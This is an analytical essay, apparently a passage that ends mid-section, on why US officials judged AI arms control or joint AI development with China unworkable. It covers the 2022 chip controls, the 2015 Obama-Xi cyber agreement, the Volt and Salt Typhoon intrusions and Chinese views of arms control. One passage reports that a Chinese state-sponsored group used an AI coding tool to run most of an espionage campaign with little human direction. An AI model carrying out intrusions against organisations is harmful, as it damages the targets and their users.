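# Why US officials judged AI arms control with China unworkable, and why they feared that sharing technology would give China the lead

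## The 2022 decision to compete and the reasons given for it

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence, and both governments treat it as a source of military and economic power. In October 2022, President Joe Biden's administration barred sales to China of the most advanced AI training chips and much of the machinery used to make them. It could instead have proposed that the two countries develop or control the technology together under shared rules, but it did not.

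Chris McGuire worked on that policy at the National Security Council (NSC), the White House staff that coordinates foreign and defence policy. Before that he had been the State Department's lead expert on arms control with Russia. In 2026 he said officials had rejected joint management because China distrusts arms control and was working against the United States in cyberspace and through its intelligence services. A partnership, he said, would have meant giving away American technology "and then losing in the end". He made a closely related case in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* the same year, when the two governments were considering a regular dialogue on AI safety.

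Arms control is an agreement between rivals that limits what they may build, hold or do with a military capability. A confidence-building measure is a voluntary step that reduces misunderstanding without limiting capabilities. The United States and the Soviet Union signed one of each in 1963, the year after the Cuban Missile Crisis brought them close to nuclear war. The Hotline Agreement set up a direct line between the two governments, and the Limited Test Ban Treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Joint management of AI would go further than either, because it would involve helping a rival build the technology, which neither superpower offered to do in 1963. A good reason to refuse one of these arrangements may not be a reason to refuse another, and McGuire moves between them when making his case.

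### What officials expected from compute

Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI models, and most of it comes from specialised chips. By 2020 researchers had evidence that models improved predictably as developers used more compute, a pattern they called the scaling laws. If the pattern held, the country with the most compute would tend to lead in frontier models, the most capable models at a given time.

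A handful of staff brought this belief into the White House in 2021. One of them, Ben Buchanan, later a special adviser on AI, recalled in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* that he could not have proved it to anyone at the time. His conviction came from a 2020 paper on scaling by Dario Amodei and others who went on to found the AI company Anthropic, and from GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released that year. McGuire said in the Council on Foreign Relations podcast episode *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working* that some colleagues were certain the scaling laws would hold, but he thought it only a strong possibility.

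Officials did not need to be certain how much compute mattered, because they expected the controls to be useful either way. If it mattered as much as they suspected, withholding it would be very valuable. If it did not, the same chips were still used for nuclear weapons work and cryptology, and Buchanan said that officials emphasized uses like these when they justified the controls in public. But the controls also carried risks. Former officials told WIRED, in *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China's AI Future*, how hard they had worked to foresee Chinese retaliation, which might have affected companies such as Apple or supplies of critical minerals. There was also a risk that a ban would push China and others to build a supply chain without American parts.

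The United States could make this bet because of its place in the chip supply chain. Nvidia, an American company, designs the leading AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them. Five toolmakers (three American, one Dutch, one Japanese) produce the vast majority of the advanced machines needed to make them. McGuire said nobody could design American technology out of this supply chain, and that gave Washington a legal claim over chips that foreign companies made abroad. The first Trump administration had used this claim in 2020 against only one Chinese company, Huawei. McGuire and his colleagues extended it to all of China for certain kinds of chips.

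### Two threats, one of them first

Sebastian Mallaby, who interviewed McGuire for the podcast, argued that officials in 2022 faced two dangers. China might acquire powerful AI, or the technology might spread to terrorists, rogue states and others reckless enough to attack with it. Mallaby thought officials had to choose between addressing one or the other, because a government that is cutting off China's chips can hardly get China's help in stopping the spread of AI. If they had put stopping the spread first, they might have offered to work with Beijing to control it.

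McGuire called this a fair point and said that he and his colleagues had thought it through. They ranked China first in large part because of the kind of power they expected AI to give. He described models that would run military logistics, make better battlefield decisions than commanders do, and give the advantage in cyberspace to whoever had the better system. A lead matters in that kind of contest between states, but it helps much less against a terrorist, who needs only a model good enough to help build a weapon. Chip controls also suited the Chinese threat, because they constrain anyone trying to fill large data centres and do not require Beijing's consent. Stopping the spread through joint control would have required that consent, and officials did not believe they could get it.

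WIRED interviewed more than ten former officials and policy experts and found the same ranking, but with more mixed motives. Some officials were concerned about artificial general intelligence, a system superior to people at every intellectual task. Others feared particular uses of AI, such as automated hacking or synthetic bioweapons. Still others were concerned about hypersonic missiles, after reports that a Chinese company may have used American software to design chips for a supercomputer that helped the Chinese military develop them. The staff who designed the policy argued over how broadly to constrain China. Nobody in WIRED's account pressed for including China, so the account provides no independent evidence of how seriously anyone considered joint management.

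By 2026 McGuire was also arguing that the two dangers had partly merged. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone can download, run and alter the models. He said the best of these models were now Chinese, so slowing China would also slow the spread. He presented this as a current fact that might change. It is a reason to keep the policy, but it does little to explain why officials adopted it.

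### McGuire's five premises

The explanation itself takes up a few minutes of conversation, more than three years after the event. It is one official's recollection, and he is defending a policy that he helped to make. CFR also produced the transcript with AI and warns that it may contain errors, so nothing should hang on a single word. With those cautions, his argument comes apart into five claims:

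1. A world in which the United States and China jointly manage AI is much riskier than one in which the United States has a significant advantage.
2. The United States could gain that advantage and keep it.
3. China would not work with the United States in good faith, because it sees arms control as something Washington did to the Soviet Union to make it lose the Cold War.
4. China's conduct showed hostility. The Chinese government regarded the United States as its main adversary and was actively working against it in cyberspace, in intelligence operations and in the gray zone, the range of hostile activity between states that stays below open war, such as hacking, covert influence and sabotage.
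5. Sharing would end in loss, as McGuire believes it has with many other technologies.

The claim that the US could keep a lasting lead does not depend on the other claims. It concerns chips, factories, money and the staying power of American policy, and China's attitude to treaties does not settle it. The judgment that joint management is riskier than an American lead depends on most of the other claims. It can guide policy only if a lasting lead is achievable. If the lead ran out after a year or two, the alternative to joint management would be a race between near-equals, and McGuire did not argue that such a race would be safer. The judgment also assumes that China is hostile, since sharing AI with a friendly government would carry little of the danger he had in mind.

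In his essay, McGuire tied China's bad faith to the balance of power. He argued that Beijing will refuse meaningful limits for as long as it believes it can catch up and does not fear reprisal for cheating. If the American lead grew much wider, he argued, China would start to want negotiations because they might restrain American capabilities too. On this view, China is unwilling partly because the gap is narrow, and its position could change if the gap widened. That is a weaker claim than the one he made in the podcast, where he said there had been "no chance" of China responding to an arms control pitch. The essay's claim is an argument about when to attempt arms control rather than an objection to it, and it depends even more on the United States being able to hold and extend its lead.

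The public record shows hostility, but that does not rule out an agreement. McGuire himself pointed out that during the Cold War the United States quietly cooperated with Moscow on permissive action links, the coded locks that keep a thief or a rogue officer from arming a nuclear weapon, even though the two states opposed each other on many fronts. Hostility does rule out, or at least makes foolish, an arrangement that depends on trust. Joint development of AI would require a great deal of trust, far more than exchanging advice about locks.

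Of the five reasons, the fear that sharing technology would give China the lead applies to the fewest agreements. A treaty that capped what each side could build would not have to involve sharing any. McGuire pointed out in his essay that the United States and the Soviet Union never assisted each other's nuclear weapons programmes. He meant this as an argument against helping China develop advanced models, but the two governments still signed arms control agreements. The United States could still lose its lead under a limit on AI if China cheated and nobody noticed. That would be a failure of verification, which McGuire's essay treats as a separate objection. He thinks any deal that constrained China's AI would be impossible to verify. When Mallaby pressed him, he also allowed that parts of a non-proliferation bargain could work amid fierce competition, without the United States giving China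 its most advanced technology.

His argument is strongest against joint development and much weaker against limits, and it does not apply to talks. He told Mallaby that no one was saying the United States should not talk to China about these issues. His essay recommends a dialogue confined to AI safety, alongside much tighter export controls, the laws that ban sales of listed technology abroad or require a license for them.

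### What officials said at the time

Three weeks before the chip rules, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, announced the change of aim behind them in a speech to a technology summit (Sullivan, 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). The United States had long followed what he called a "sliding scale", which required it to stay only a couple of generations ahead. The technology China could buy therefore improved each time the frontier moved, and the gap stayed about the same. Sullivan said that this no longer suited the strategic environment, and that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips.

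That speech clearly matches parts of McGuire's account. Sullivan described a competitor determined to overtake the United States in technology and willing to spend almost without limit to do so. He wanted to stop rivals from stealing intellectual property and from using American technology against the United States. He was also encouraged by the controls that Washington and its allies had imposed on Russia earlier that year, which he said had forced Russia to use dishwasher chips in military equipment. He suggested that such controls could wear down an adversary's forces over time. But he said nothing about arms control, joint management of AI or China's willingness to negotiate. The omission proves little, because a speech on industrial and technology policy is not an obvious place to raise these subjects, but it leaves McGuire's memory as the main evidence that officials considered an agreement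 with China in 2022 and rejected it for the reasons he gives.

Brookings' *Global China* (2022) records answers that Tarun Chhabra, the NSC's senior director for technology and national security, gave to questions two weeks after the speech. They support McGuire on one point that might otherwise look like hindsight. Asked about new restrictions on Nvidia's most advanced chips, Chhabra named large language models and weapons development among the concerns, two months before ChatGPT made such models famous. He mentioned nuclear diplomacy only in passing, remarking that the government now had to discuss export controls with its allies as intensively as it had once discussed missiles.

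Chhabra was more guarded than McGuire would later be about how long a lead might last. He said the tools for making chips were very hard to copy and that copying them would take China a great deal of money and time, but he did not say it was impossible. Buchanan later argued that a lead in compute "buys us time", and that the United States gets no credit for that time if it wastes it. Gina Raimondo, whose Commerce Department enforced the controls, had even less faith in a lasting lead. According to WIRED, toward the end of Biden's term she called trying to hold China back "a fool's errand" and described the controls as speed bumps. McGuire's talk of enduring advantages is therefore at the confident end of the range of officials' views, and his argument depends on the lead lasting.

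### Sullivan's version

Sullivan has since described a more modest aim than the slogan of the largest possible lead suggests. He told The Wire China in 2026 that even before ChatGPT, he and his colleagues were convinced that AI would transform nearly everything and that compute was central to it. He said the aim was to stop selling China chips just one generation old, not to cut off technology in general. He preferred the phrase "small yard, high fence", meaning strict controls on a few technologies with serious military uses and open trade in the rest. Critics have combined the two slogans. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* treats them as a single "Sullivan Doctrine" and recommends pairing competition with cooperation on AI governance.

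In practice, the lead was as large as other considerations allowed. Sullivan listed several in ChinaTalk's *Jake Sullivan*: the risk of retaliation, the wish to impose controls only where there was a real national security concern, and the need for support from allies and companies. Buchanan, whose view was maximalist, accepted that someone in Sullivan's position had to balance these considerations.

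In 2022 Sullivan convened an exercise in the Situation Room on how an AI arms race with China might unfold, with scenarios ranging from trade wars to real wars. The results remain classified, but in The Verge's *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy*, Sullivan disclosed one assumption, which was that American export controls would continue. President Trump later relaxed them, and Sullivan conceded that leaving this possibility out was perhaps "a failure of imagination". In his answer, he did not say whether any scenario had the two countries managing AI together. The omission shows a weakness in the idea of a lasting lead, which depended on later presidents wanting to keep it.

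Sullivan calls the wider strategy managed competition. He told The Wire China that he began from two beliefs, that China was determined to surpass the United States as the leading power and that the two countries would have to live alongside each other whatever the outcome. He concluded that the United States should compete hard, talk constantly with China to keep competition from turning into conflict, and leave room for cooperation where interests overlapped. *Implementing the Biden Administration's China Strategy* (Chivvis and Hsia, 2026) similarly describes the approach as strategic competition with an eye toward coexistence.

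Sullivan also rejects joint management, but for a different reason. In a 2025 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*, he called competition a "chronic condition" that no grand bargain would cure. McGuire takes the Soviet case as the reason China will not negotiate, but Sullivan's argument does not depend on how China interprets the Cold War, and it leaves room for smaller agreements. He described direct talks with China about AI risks as "a modern version of arms control", though he was using the term loosely, since talks that limit nothing are at most a confidence-building measure. He treats the Soviet case as a model, saying that the United States managed both arms control and non-proliferation quite effectively with the Soviet Union.

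McGuire and Sullivan may disagree partly because of timing. McGuire was explaining a decision made in 2022, while Sullivan was speaking after he left office, when models were far stronger. Three days before leaving, Sullivan told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that the next few years would determine both whether AI led to catastrophe and which country prevailed. A year later, in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) argued that neither country could safely race ahead without engaging the other on the gravest dangers. He knew of Chinese hostility, having dealt as national security adviser with Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state operation that planted malware in American critical infrastructure, but his White House still opened a dialogue with Beijing on AI risk.

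## What Chinese cyber and intelligence operations show about a possible agreement

McGuire rejected joint management of AI partly because of China's conduct in cyberspace, intelligence operations and the gray zone. He gave no examples in the CFR podcast, but several Chinese operations are now public. They might support any of three conclusions: that China's aims are hostile, that China will break its promises, or that China can hide its violations or get away with denying them.

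Whether China is hostile, whether it breaks its promises, and whether it could cheat without being caught quickly are separate questions that need separate evidence. A hostile government may still keep a bargain that suits it, and spying on a rival breaks no promise if the government never agreed to stop. Even a government willing to cheat can do little damage if the other side will catch it quickly. Most of the known operations are evidence of hostility and skill. Judging whether Beijing keeps its word requires a case in which it promised to restrain its hackers, as it did in 2015.

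### The agreement between Obama and Xi

For years Chinese hackers had been stealing trade secrets from American companies on a huge scale. In February 2013 the security firm Mandiant traced much of this theft to one unit of China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The Justice Department charged five of the unit's officers in May 2014. In April 2015 President Barack Obama signed an order allowing sanctions over hacking, and by summer his officials were preparing to sanction Chinese companies. China's president, Xi Jinping, was due to visit Washington in September. Segal and Laskai argue in *A New Old Threat* that sanctions would have overshadowed the visit, and that Beijing sent Meng Jianzhu, one of the Communist Party's highest-ranking officials, to negotiate an agreement.

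The White House fact sheet *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015) sets out the terms in four paragraphs. Each government promised not to "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of intellectual property by hacking "with the intent of providing competitive advantages" to companies. The other provisions were confidence-building measures. The two sides would answer each other's requests for help with investigations, hold a ministerial dialogue twice a year, set up a hotline and convene senior experts to discuss norms for cyberspace. The agreement included no inspections or penalties, and it did not require either government to give up any hackers or tools.

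American negotiators wanted the limit to be narrow. *The Obama-Xi Summit and the Prospects for a Global Norm* (Burke, 2021) explains that the United States objected to hacking for commercial gain but accepted hacking for national security. No Chinese leader had recognised that distinction before. Beijing had called it hypocritical, especially after Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed the extent of American surveillance in 2013. A 2018 commentary in The Diplomat cited the security scholar Herbert Lin's point that the wording exempted a wide range of espionage, and added that Washington wanted its own agencies to remain free to carry out such spying.

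McGuire saw no chance of China responding to an arms control proposal, yet in 2015 Beijing accepted a limit on what its hackers could do, on American terms and under threat of sanctions. It later reached similar agreements with Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom. Two months after the summit, the leaders of the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, adopted almost the same wording. Restraint in one kind of espionage is a much smaller concession than a limit on AI would be, but Beijing has sometimes bargained over a field in which it was working against the United States.

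### Whether the theft fell or became harder to see

The best-known figures come from *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by FireEye, the security company that had bought Mandiant. The report covers 72 groups that FireEye believed were based in China or served Chinese state interests. It counts 262 successful intrusions by these groups, 182 of them into American networks, and charts how many intrusions were active each month. Segal and Laskai cite a fall from 60 in February 2013 to fewer than ten in May 2016. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) gives a fall from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016.

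Most of that fall came before the promise. FireEye dated the start of the decline to the middle of 2014, more than a year before the summit. Activity dropped again shortly before Xi's visit, and FireEye suspected that Beijing might have arranged this to avoid bad publicity. Its analysts saw the agreement as part of a change that had been under way for years. They attributed it partly to Xi, who was centralising the military's hacking and punishing officers who used state resources for their own ends. They also credited public exposure, the 2014 charges and the threat of sanctions. Kevin Mandia, Mandiant's founder and by then FireEye's chief executive, gave similar reasons in Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016).

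So the counts are weak evidence that anyone held back because of the promise itself. They are better evidence that Beijing responds to outside pressure, which here included exposure, criminal charges and threatened sanctions. This fits the argument in McGuire's essay that China will refuse real limits as long as it doesn't fear reprisal for cheating.

The counts are open to doubt. FireEye could count only the intrusions it saw, and a sceptic quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Are China's hackers shying away from US targets?* called the sample small. An analysis in China-US Focus suggested that American companies felt less need to name Chinese attackers in the year after the summit, and that the hackers had turned to fewer and stealthier operations, which made Beijing's denials more plausible. Another security firm, CrowdStrike, reported new intrusions within three weeks of the agreement.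 It also saw work moving from the army to civilian security agencies and, according to The Christian Science Monitor, found no sign that China's underlying intentions had changed. David Sanger reported in a *New York Times* article excerpted by China Digital Times (2016) that American intelligence officials worried those agencies could claim to be stealing national security secrets, a claim that is hard to refute when the target is the design of a satellite or a ship.

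Two details suggest that some of the restraint was real. One of the groups in FireEye's study broke into an American software company in 2012, then returned in 2014 and packaged data on navigation projects, probably to remove it. In early 2016 it looked at files from the same project but took nothing. FireEye and other firms also saw Chinese hackers step up their spying on political and military targets in Russia, Japan, South Korea and elsewhere, which suggests that better hiding alone doesn't explain the drop in detected theft from American companies. Most likely, commercial theft from these companies did fall, the hackers who remained became more careful, and nobody outside China can say how much of the drop each change explains.

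### How the promise broke down

In late 2017 the Justice Department charged three employees of Boyusec, a Chinese security company, with hacking Moody's Analytics, Siemens and the satellite navigation company Trimble for commercial advantage and private gain. Boyusec was nominally private, but The Strategist's *Careful what you wish for* describes it as an apparent contractor for the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. In March 2018 the Office of the US Trade Representative, which was building a case for tariffs, formally found that China had broken the agreement. Asia Times quotes the office's conclusion that China "continues its policy and practice" of hacking American companies for their trade secrets.

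Other parts of the government were less definite. *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage* (Mitchell, 2018) reported that the State Department was still monitoring compliance in July and was open to more dialogue. In November Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency (NSA), the main US electronic spying agency, said China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement. But he added that the question was not clear-cut and that attacks had fallen "dramatically" since 2015, the South China Morning Post reported. The Strategist considered the Trade Representative's evidence of theft after 2015 limited, but argued that more professional Chinese hackers posed a greater long-term challenge than the noisy ones they replaced.

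Segal and Laskai give two possible reasons why Beijing went back to commercial theft, if it ever stopped. Beijing may never have meant to give it up. It was already planning to shift the work from easily detected army units to more skilled intelligence officers, and the agreement let it take diplomatic credit for the lull. Alternatively, Beijing's restraint may have depended on good relations, and ended once the Trump administration imposed tariffs and restricted Chinese investment, leaving Beijing little to gain from holding back. Burke adds that Xi may have seen the understanding as a personal one with Obama that expired when Obama left office.

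Burke also suggests that the agreement's wording may have been at fault. It banned theft for commercial purposes, but many technologies have both civilian and military uses. A Chinese official could regard stealing a chip design as national security work and believe that he was keeping the agreement. Trump administration officials had made this view easier to hold by arguing that economic security was part of national security. FireEye's analysts wrote in 2016 that they often could not tell commercial from military espionage without knowing where the stolen data ended up.

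These explanations lead to different expectations of an AI agreement. If Beijing signed in 2015 only to buy time, it could do the same again. If it stopped complying because the benefits had gone, an agreement might last as long as both sides had something to lose. If the problem was unclear wording, a clearer rule might work better. The evidence does not show which explanation is right, because all three predict a fall in visible hacking followed by quieter theft. By the American account, China broke its promise partially and gradually, after conditions had changed on both sides. That record is bad enough to rule out relying on Beijing's word alone, but it does not show that Beijing would break any agreement regardless of the terms and penalties.

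### Volt Typhoon

In May 2023, Microsoft exposed a group of Chinese hackers that it named Volt Typhoon. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which share intelligence as the Five Eyes, published a joint advisory on the same activity on 24 May, Security Magazine reported. According to The Record, investigators first found the hackers in infrastructure organisations in Guam and near military bases elsewhere in the United States. Guam is an American island in the western Pacific whose air and naval bases would be important in a war over Taiwan.

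American agencies published a fuller account in February 2024. CISA, the federal agency that protects infrastructure from hacking, said that it, the NSA and the FBI had confirmed break-ins at multiple organisations, mostly in communications, energy, transport and water. TechTarget's *CISA Volt Typhoon had access to some US targets for 5 years* reported that the hackers had kept their access to some networks for at least five years. They had also collected information on equipment such as relays and switchgear.

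The agencies based their account on investigations at the victims' sites. They judged that neither the choice of targets nor the hackers' behaviour fitted ordinary spying, and concluded with "high confidence" that the hackers were preparing to move from office computers to the systems that run physical equipment so they could disrupt it. The US transport security agency published a statement with the advisory (TSA, 2024) in which officials described a shift in Chinese activity from espionage to preparing for possible attacks in a major crisis or war.

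The Diplomat reported that in 2023 the Chinese Foreign Ministry dismissed the accusation that China had hacked American infrastructure as a "collective disinformation campaign" and called the NSA the world's biggest hacking group. Beijing also blamed the intrusions on a criminal group. Chinese officials appeared to change their position at a closed meeting in Geneva in December 2024. The Benton Institute's *In Secret Meeting, China Acknowledged Role in U.S. Infrastructure Hacks* summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report that the officials linked the intrusions to growing American support for Taiwan. SecurityWeek noted that the remarks were "indirect and somewhat ambiguous", but the American delegation took them as a tacit admission and a warning to stay out of a conflict over Taiwan.

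This case supports McGuire's claim of hostility more than any other public case. Breaking into a water utility is of little use for ordinary spying, but it would help a government that wanted to cause disorder in American cities during a war. Officials disclosed the hacking seven months after the chip controls, so it cannot have been part of the public argument for them. By then, though, the hackers had been inside some networks for years.

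The hostility is also conditional. If the American reading is right, Beijing was preparing to hurt the United States if the two went to war over Taiwan, and wanted Washington to know it. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union kept missiles aimed at each other's cities for a similar purpose, and both came to see those missiles as a reason to negotiate limits.

Volt Typhoon is much weaker evidence that China breaks its promises, because the 2015 agreement covered only commercial theft. At the same summit, the two governments also welcomed a report by United Nations experts that recommended voluntary norms, including one that states not intentionally damage each other's critical infrastructure. The hackers acquired the means to do such damage, but as far as anyone has disclosed, they have not done any. A Chinese official could therefore argue that they had not broken the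 norm's terms, even if an American official could fairly say they had violated its spirit.

On concealment, the case supports the pessimists. The hackers went undetected in a network for five years, partly by "living off the land", that is, by using ordinary tools already present on the network instead of distinctive malware. Denial was much less effective, because once investigators had found the intrusions, five governments publicly blamed China despite Beijing's protests. For anyone designing an agreement, the greater worry is therefore the period before a violation is discovered.

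### Salt Typhoon and the campaign run by an AI model

Salt Typhoon, a separate group of Chinese state hackers, broke into the networks of several American telephone and internet companies. The break-ins became public in the autumn of 2024. According to SC Media, they exposed US officials' text messages and phone calls. American agencies attributed the operation to China that November, and Beijing denied it. The NSA and partners including Canada, Japan and New Zealand later also warned of Chinese state-backed campaigns to gain long-term access to telecommunications, government and military networks around the world (GovConExec, *NSA, Allied Partners Detail China-Backed Cyberattacks on Critical Networks*).

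Intelligence services exist to read adversaries' messages, and the United States had insisted that the 2015 agreement exempt such spying. Salt Typhoon was a serious loss for American security, and it shows that Chinese hackers can get deep into well-resourced companies. But it didn't break any promise Beijing made in 2015, so it reveals little about how Beijing would treat activities that an agreement did forbid.

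In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding tool to carry out 80 to 90 per cent of an espionage campaign without human direction. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, report that the group targeted about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government, and that roughly four intrusions succeeded. Anthropic described the campaign as the first reported case of its kind.

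A success rate of around one in eight is modest, but it is already a poor guide to what such campaigns could achieve. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a newer model, Mythos Preview, had found thousands of previously unknown flaws across every major operating system and browser. Fewer people can now run more operations, which makes it cheaper for a government to spy or prepare for sabotage. This makes any agreement on AI and hacking more important, but it does not show whether Beijing would keep one. Some of the targets were private companies, and if the group wanted their secrets for the benefit of Chinese competitors, the campaign would have breached the 2015 promise. The group's purpose is not public, so the problem that FireEye described in 2016 recurs.

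Unlike Volt Typhoon, the campaign came to light because the hackers were using an American company's product and the company could see what they were doing. It could not have seen this if they had been running an open-weight model on their own machines. An agreement that relied on AI companies to notice and report misuse would work only while attackers needed models that those companies host.

### Whether a government that spies will break a treaty

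The United States and the Soviet Union spied on each other throughout the Cold War and still signed treaties. American newspapers called 1985 the "year of the spy" after a run of arrests, including members of a ring that had sold US Navy codes to Moscow. Two years later, the two governments agreed to destroy all their intermediate-range ground-launched missiles. Some spying even helped arms control, because the 1972 treaties relied on each side's satellites to check on the other and forbade interference with them.

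The Soviet Union did break some of its agreements. It built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in violation of the 1972 treaty on missile defences, and American satellites found it. It also signed a ban on biological weapons in 1972 and then secretly expanded its programme. That ban had no inspections, and the West learned the programme's true scale only from defectors, years later. The Soviet Union was equally hostile in both cases, but the United States could detect the radar sooner. Whether anyone could detect a breach of an AI agreement is a separate and harder problem, because data centres and hidden hackers leave different traces.

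Dodge and Hochberg argue, without relying on evidence of spying, that China would sign an AI treaty intending to cheat, because American courts and agencies would make American companies obey it while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. They cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles, the Soviet record, and China's habit of accepting the benefits of trade agreements while avoiding the obligations. This evidence bears more directly on whether states keep treaties than gray-zone operations do, but it is selective because it omits the weapons that both superpowers verifiably destroyed. Their argument is also hard to reconcile with McGuire's. They believe that Beijing strongly prefers AI arms control because it expects to gain from cheating, while McGuire believes that Beijing rejects arms control as an American trick. The two claims need different tests,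 and evidence for one may count against the other.

The United States also conducts cyber operations. In 2018 its Cyber Command adopted a strategy of "defending forward", which means disrupting hostile activity at its source, even when that activity falls well short of armed conflict. In May 2026 Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* reported that the NSA was testing Mythos and that both governments were trying out advanced models for offensive hacking. If such operations proved that a state could not keep an agreement, China would have equal reason to reject an American signature.

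This does not make the two countries' conduct equivalent. The United States says it does not steal trade secrets for its companies, and there is strong evidence that China did so for years. But neither country's gray-zone operations show that it would break a treaty, because they show only what it will do where it has accepted no limit. The operations are still a reason not to develop AI jointly, since each side would have to let the other near its most valuable systems.

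### Why cyber norms may be the closer precedent

Nuclear treaties mostly limited objects such as missile silos and submarines, which inspectors could count because they are large, expensive, hard to disguise and usually in the hands of a government. Hacking tools are software that a government can copy, conceal and use for many purposes, so the 2015 agreement left each country's hackers in place and tried to restrict what they did. AI models can also be copied, concealed and used for many purposes. Dodge and Hochberg, who oppose any agreement, point out that the same model can draft a legal brief and then help with an email scam, with no visible change for an inspector to find.

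In *National Security AI and the Hurdles to International Regulation*, Deeks (2023) argues that rules for AI in national security are more likely to develop the way rules for hostile cyber operations have. Deeks was deputy legal adviser at the National Security Council in 2021 and 2022, when the chip controls were taking shape. She considers nuclear analogies deeply flawed and expects global agreement to be very difficult without an international crisis. In the meantime, she thinks small groups of like-minded states will develop AI according to their own values and use espionage, covert action, sanctions and criminal charges against adversaries that misuse it.

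That is close to what happened after 2015. Security companies and intelligence agencies detected intrusions, and governments named the culprits, brought charges and imposed tariffs. No inspectors were involved, and proof was rarely complete. FireEye's analysts wrote that they never had a "smoking gun" and had to piece together clues such as a group's tools, working hours and language settings. They also doubted that Beijing directed all 72 groups equally, because China's hackers included soldiers, contractors, patriotic volunteers and criminals. A rule on the use of AI would raise the same difficulty, since many people outside government can run a capable model.

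The comparison works best for agreements on how states use AI. It works less well for limits on developing the most capable models, because that takes large data centres and specialised chips, which are easier to find than a team of hackers. Partial compliance and slow detection may also be tolerable in an agreement on hacking but ruinous in one that requires the leading country to hold back. When China resumed commercial theft, the United States lost trade secrets but could respond months or years later with charges and tariffs. If China secretly broke a limit on frontier development, it might take the lead before Washington noticed, and a late response might not restore the American position.

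The cyber record suggests how to word rules on the use of AI. The 2015 agreement banned theft only if it had a particular motive, which outsiders could rarely establish. The UN experts' norm named a type of target but covered only damage, so hackers could secure access for later use without clearly breaking it. A promise not to use AI to enter certain systems at all, such as water supplies or the networks that control nuclear weapons, would leave less room for argument once someone had found an intruder, but it would not help investigators find one sooner.

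An agreement would also have to give Beijing a reason to accept it. In 2015 Washington threatened sanctions, and Beijing negotiated to avoid them. In 2022 Washington imposed the chip controls without first offering to hold them back in exchange for restraint. It could still offer to relax them, but McGuire and others who see the controls as the source of the American lead would consider that too large a concession.

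## How China's government sees arms control

McGuire says that Beijing regards arms control as a tool strong countries use to hold down weaker ones, and thinks the Soviet Union weakened its position by agreeing to it. He expects China to see any limit on its AI the same way. Most of the evidence concerns nuclear weapons, because other governments have pressed China to accept limits on those since 1963.

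Chinese experts largely confirm the first belief. In *Why Isn't China Interested in Nuclear Risk Reduction?* (2025), Wu Riqiang, a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, traces it to the history of nuclear testing. In 1963, a year before China's first nuclear test, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain tried to get China to join the Limited Test Ban Treaty. Later proposals to restrict testing strengthened Beijing's suspicion that the superpowers would test as much as they needed and then write treaties to stop everyone else. By the time China signed a complete test ban in 1996, the United States had carried out 1,050 tests and China 45. Wu argues that the ban kept Chinese warheads at a low technical level.

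*China's Atomic Pessimism and the Future of Arms Control* (Hiim and Trøan, 2021) surveyed a decade of writing by Chinese strategists. Many saw American calls for arms control as a trap to lock in US nuclear superiority, weaken China's deterrent and win the moral high ground. Their distrust hardened during Donald Trump's first term, when Washington pressed China to join its nuclear talks with Russia. The American envoy, Marshall Billingslea, said in 2020 that the United States knew how to "spend the adversary into oblivion". The analyst Tong Zhao, quoted by The Japan Times (2020), said China viewed the American push as "purely insincere, hypocritical, and hostile".

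### What the army's strategists wrote

McGuire's essay mentions leading People's Liberation Army strategists who describe arms control as a "struggle". The word appears in the 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, an authoritative book by the Chinese Academy of Military Sciences. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, published translated passages in *The Chinese Military Updates Chinese Nuclear Strategy* (2015).

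The strategists wrote that large nuclear powers use arms control to protect their superiority and weaken their opponents. But in the same passage they said it also helps prevent nuclear war, limits the damage if war comes and saves money. They called disarmament an important trend, consistent with China's nuclear policy, and wanted China to "take on the proper responsibility" for it.

Their advice was mostly about timing. They argued that China's nuclear forces were small and weak, so an agreement would affect them more than it would affect a large arsenal. China should not act hastily, before conditions were right or when it had misjudged its opponents' motives. It should first build up its strength, which was the basis for bargaining, and prepare to join serious negotiations later. Wu cites estimates that the Chinese stockpile grew from about 260 warheads in 2015 to 600 in 2025.

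At least one officer has gone further. In an article summarised by CSIS, a Washington research institute that translates Chinese policy writing, PLA researcher Ge Jun argues that Beijing should pursue confidence-building measures with the United States. Ge draws on American and Soviet practice and recommends private channels and roughly equal concessions. Neither this one article nor the word "struggle" on its own is enough to establish the army's view.

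### The lesson of the Soviet concessions

The second belief is harder to document. McGuire writes that PLA strategists blame concessions in arms talks for weakening the Soviet Union and contributing to its decline, but he doesn't quote them. The translated excerpts don't include this argument. They give a milder account of the Cold War, in which the two superpowers reached a balance of terror, recognised that nobody could win a nuclear war and chose to restrain themselves. McGuire may have read Chinese texts that make the stronger claim, but so far his statement is the only evidence for it.

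Wu, a civilian, describes at length in *Arms Control and Global Strategic Stability in Great Power Competition* how Mikhail Gorbachev made one concession after another in the 1980s. Gorbachev agreed to leave British and French missiles out of the count, then to destroy all intermediate-range missiles, and he surprised the Americans by offering to halve strategic weapons.

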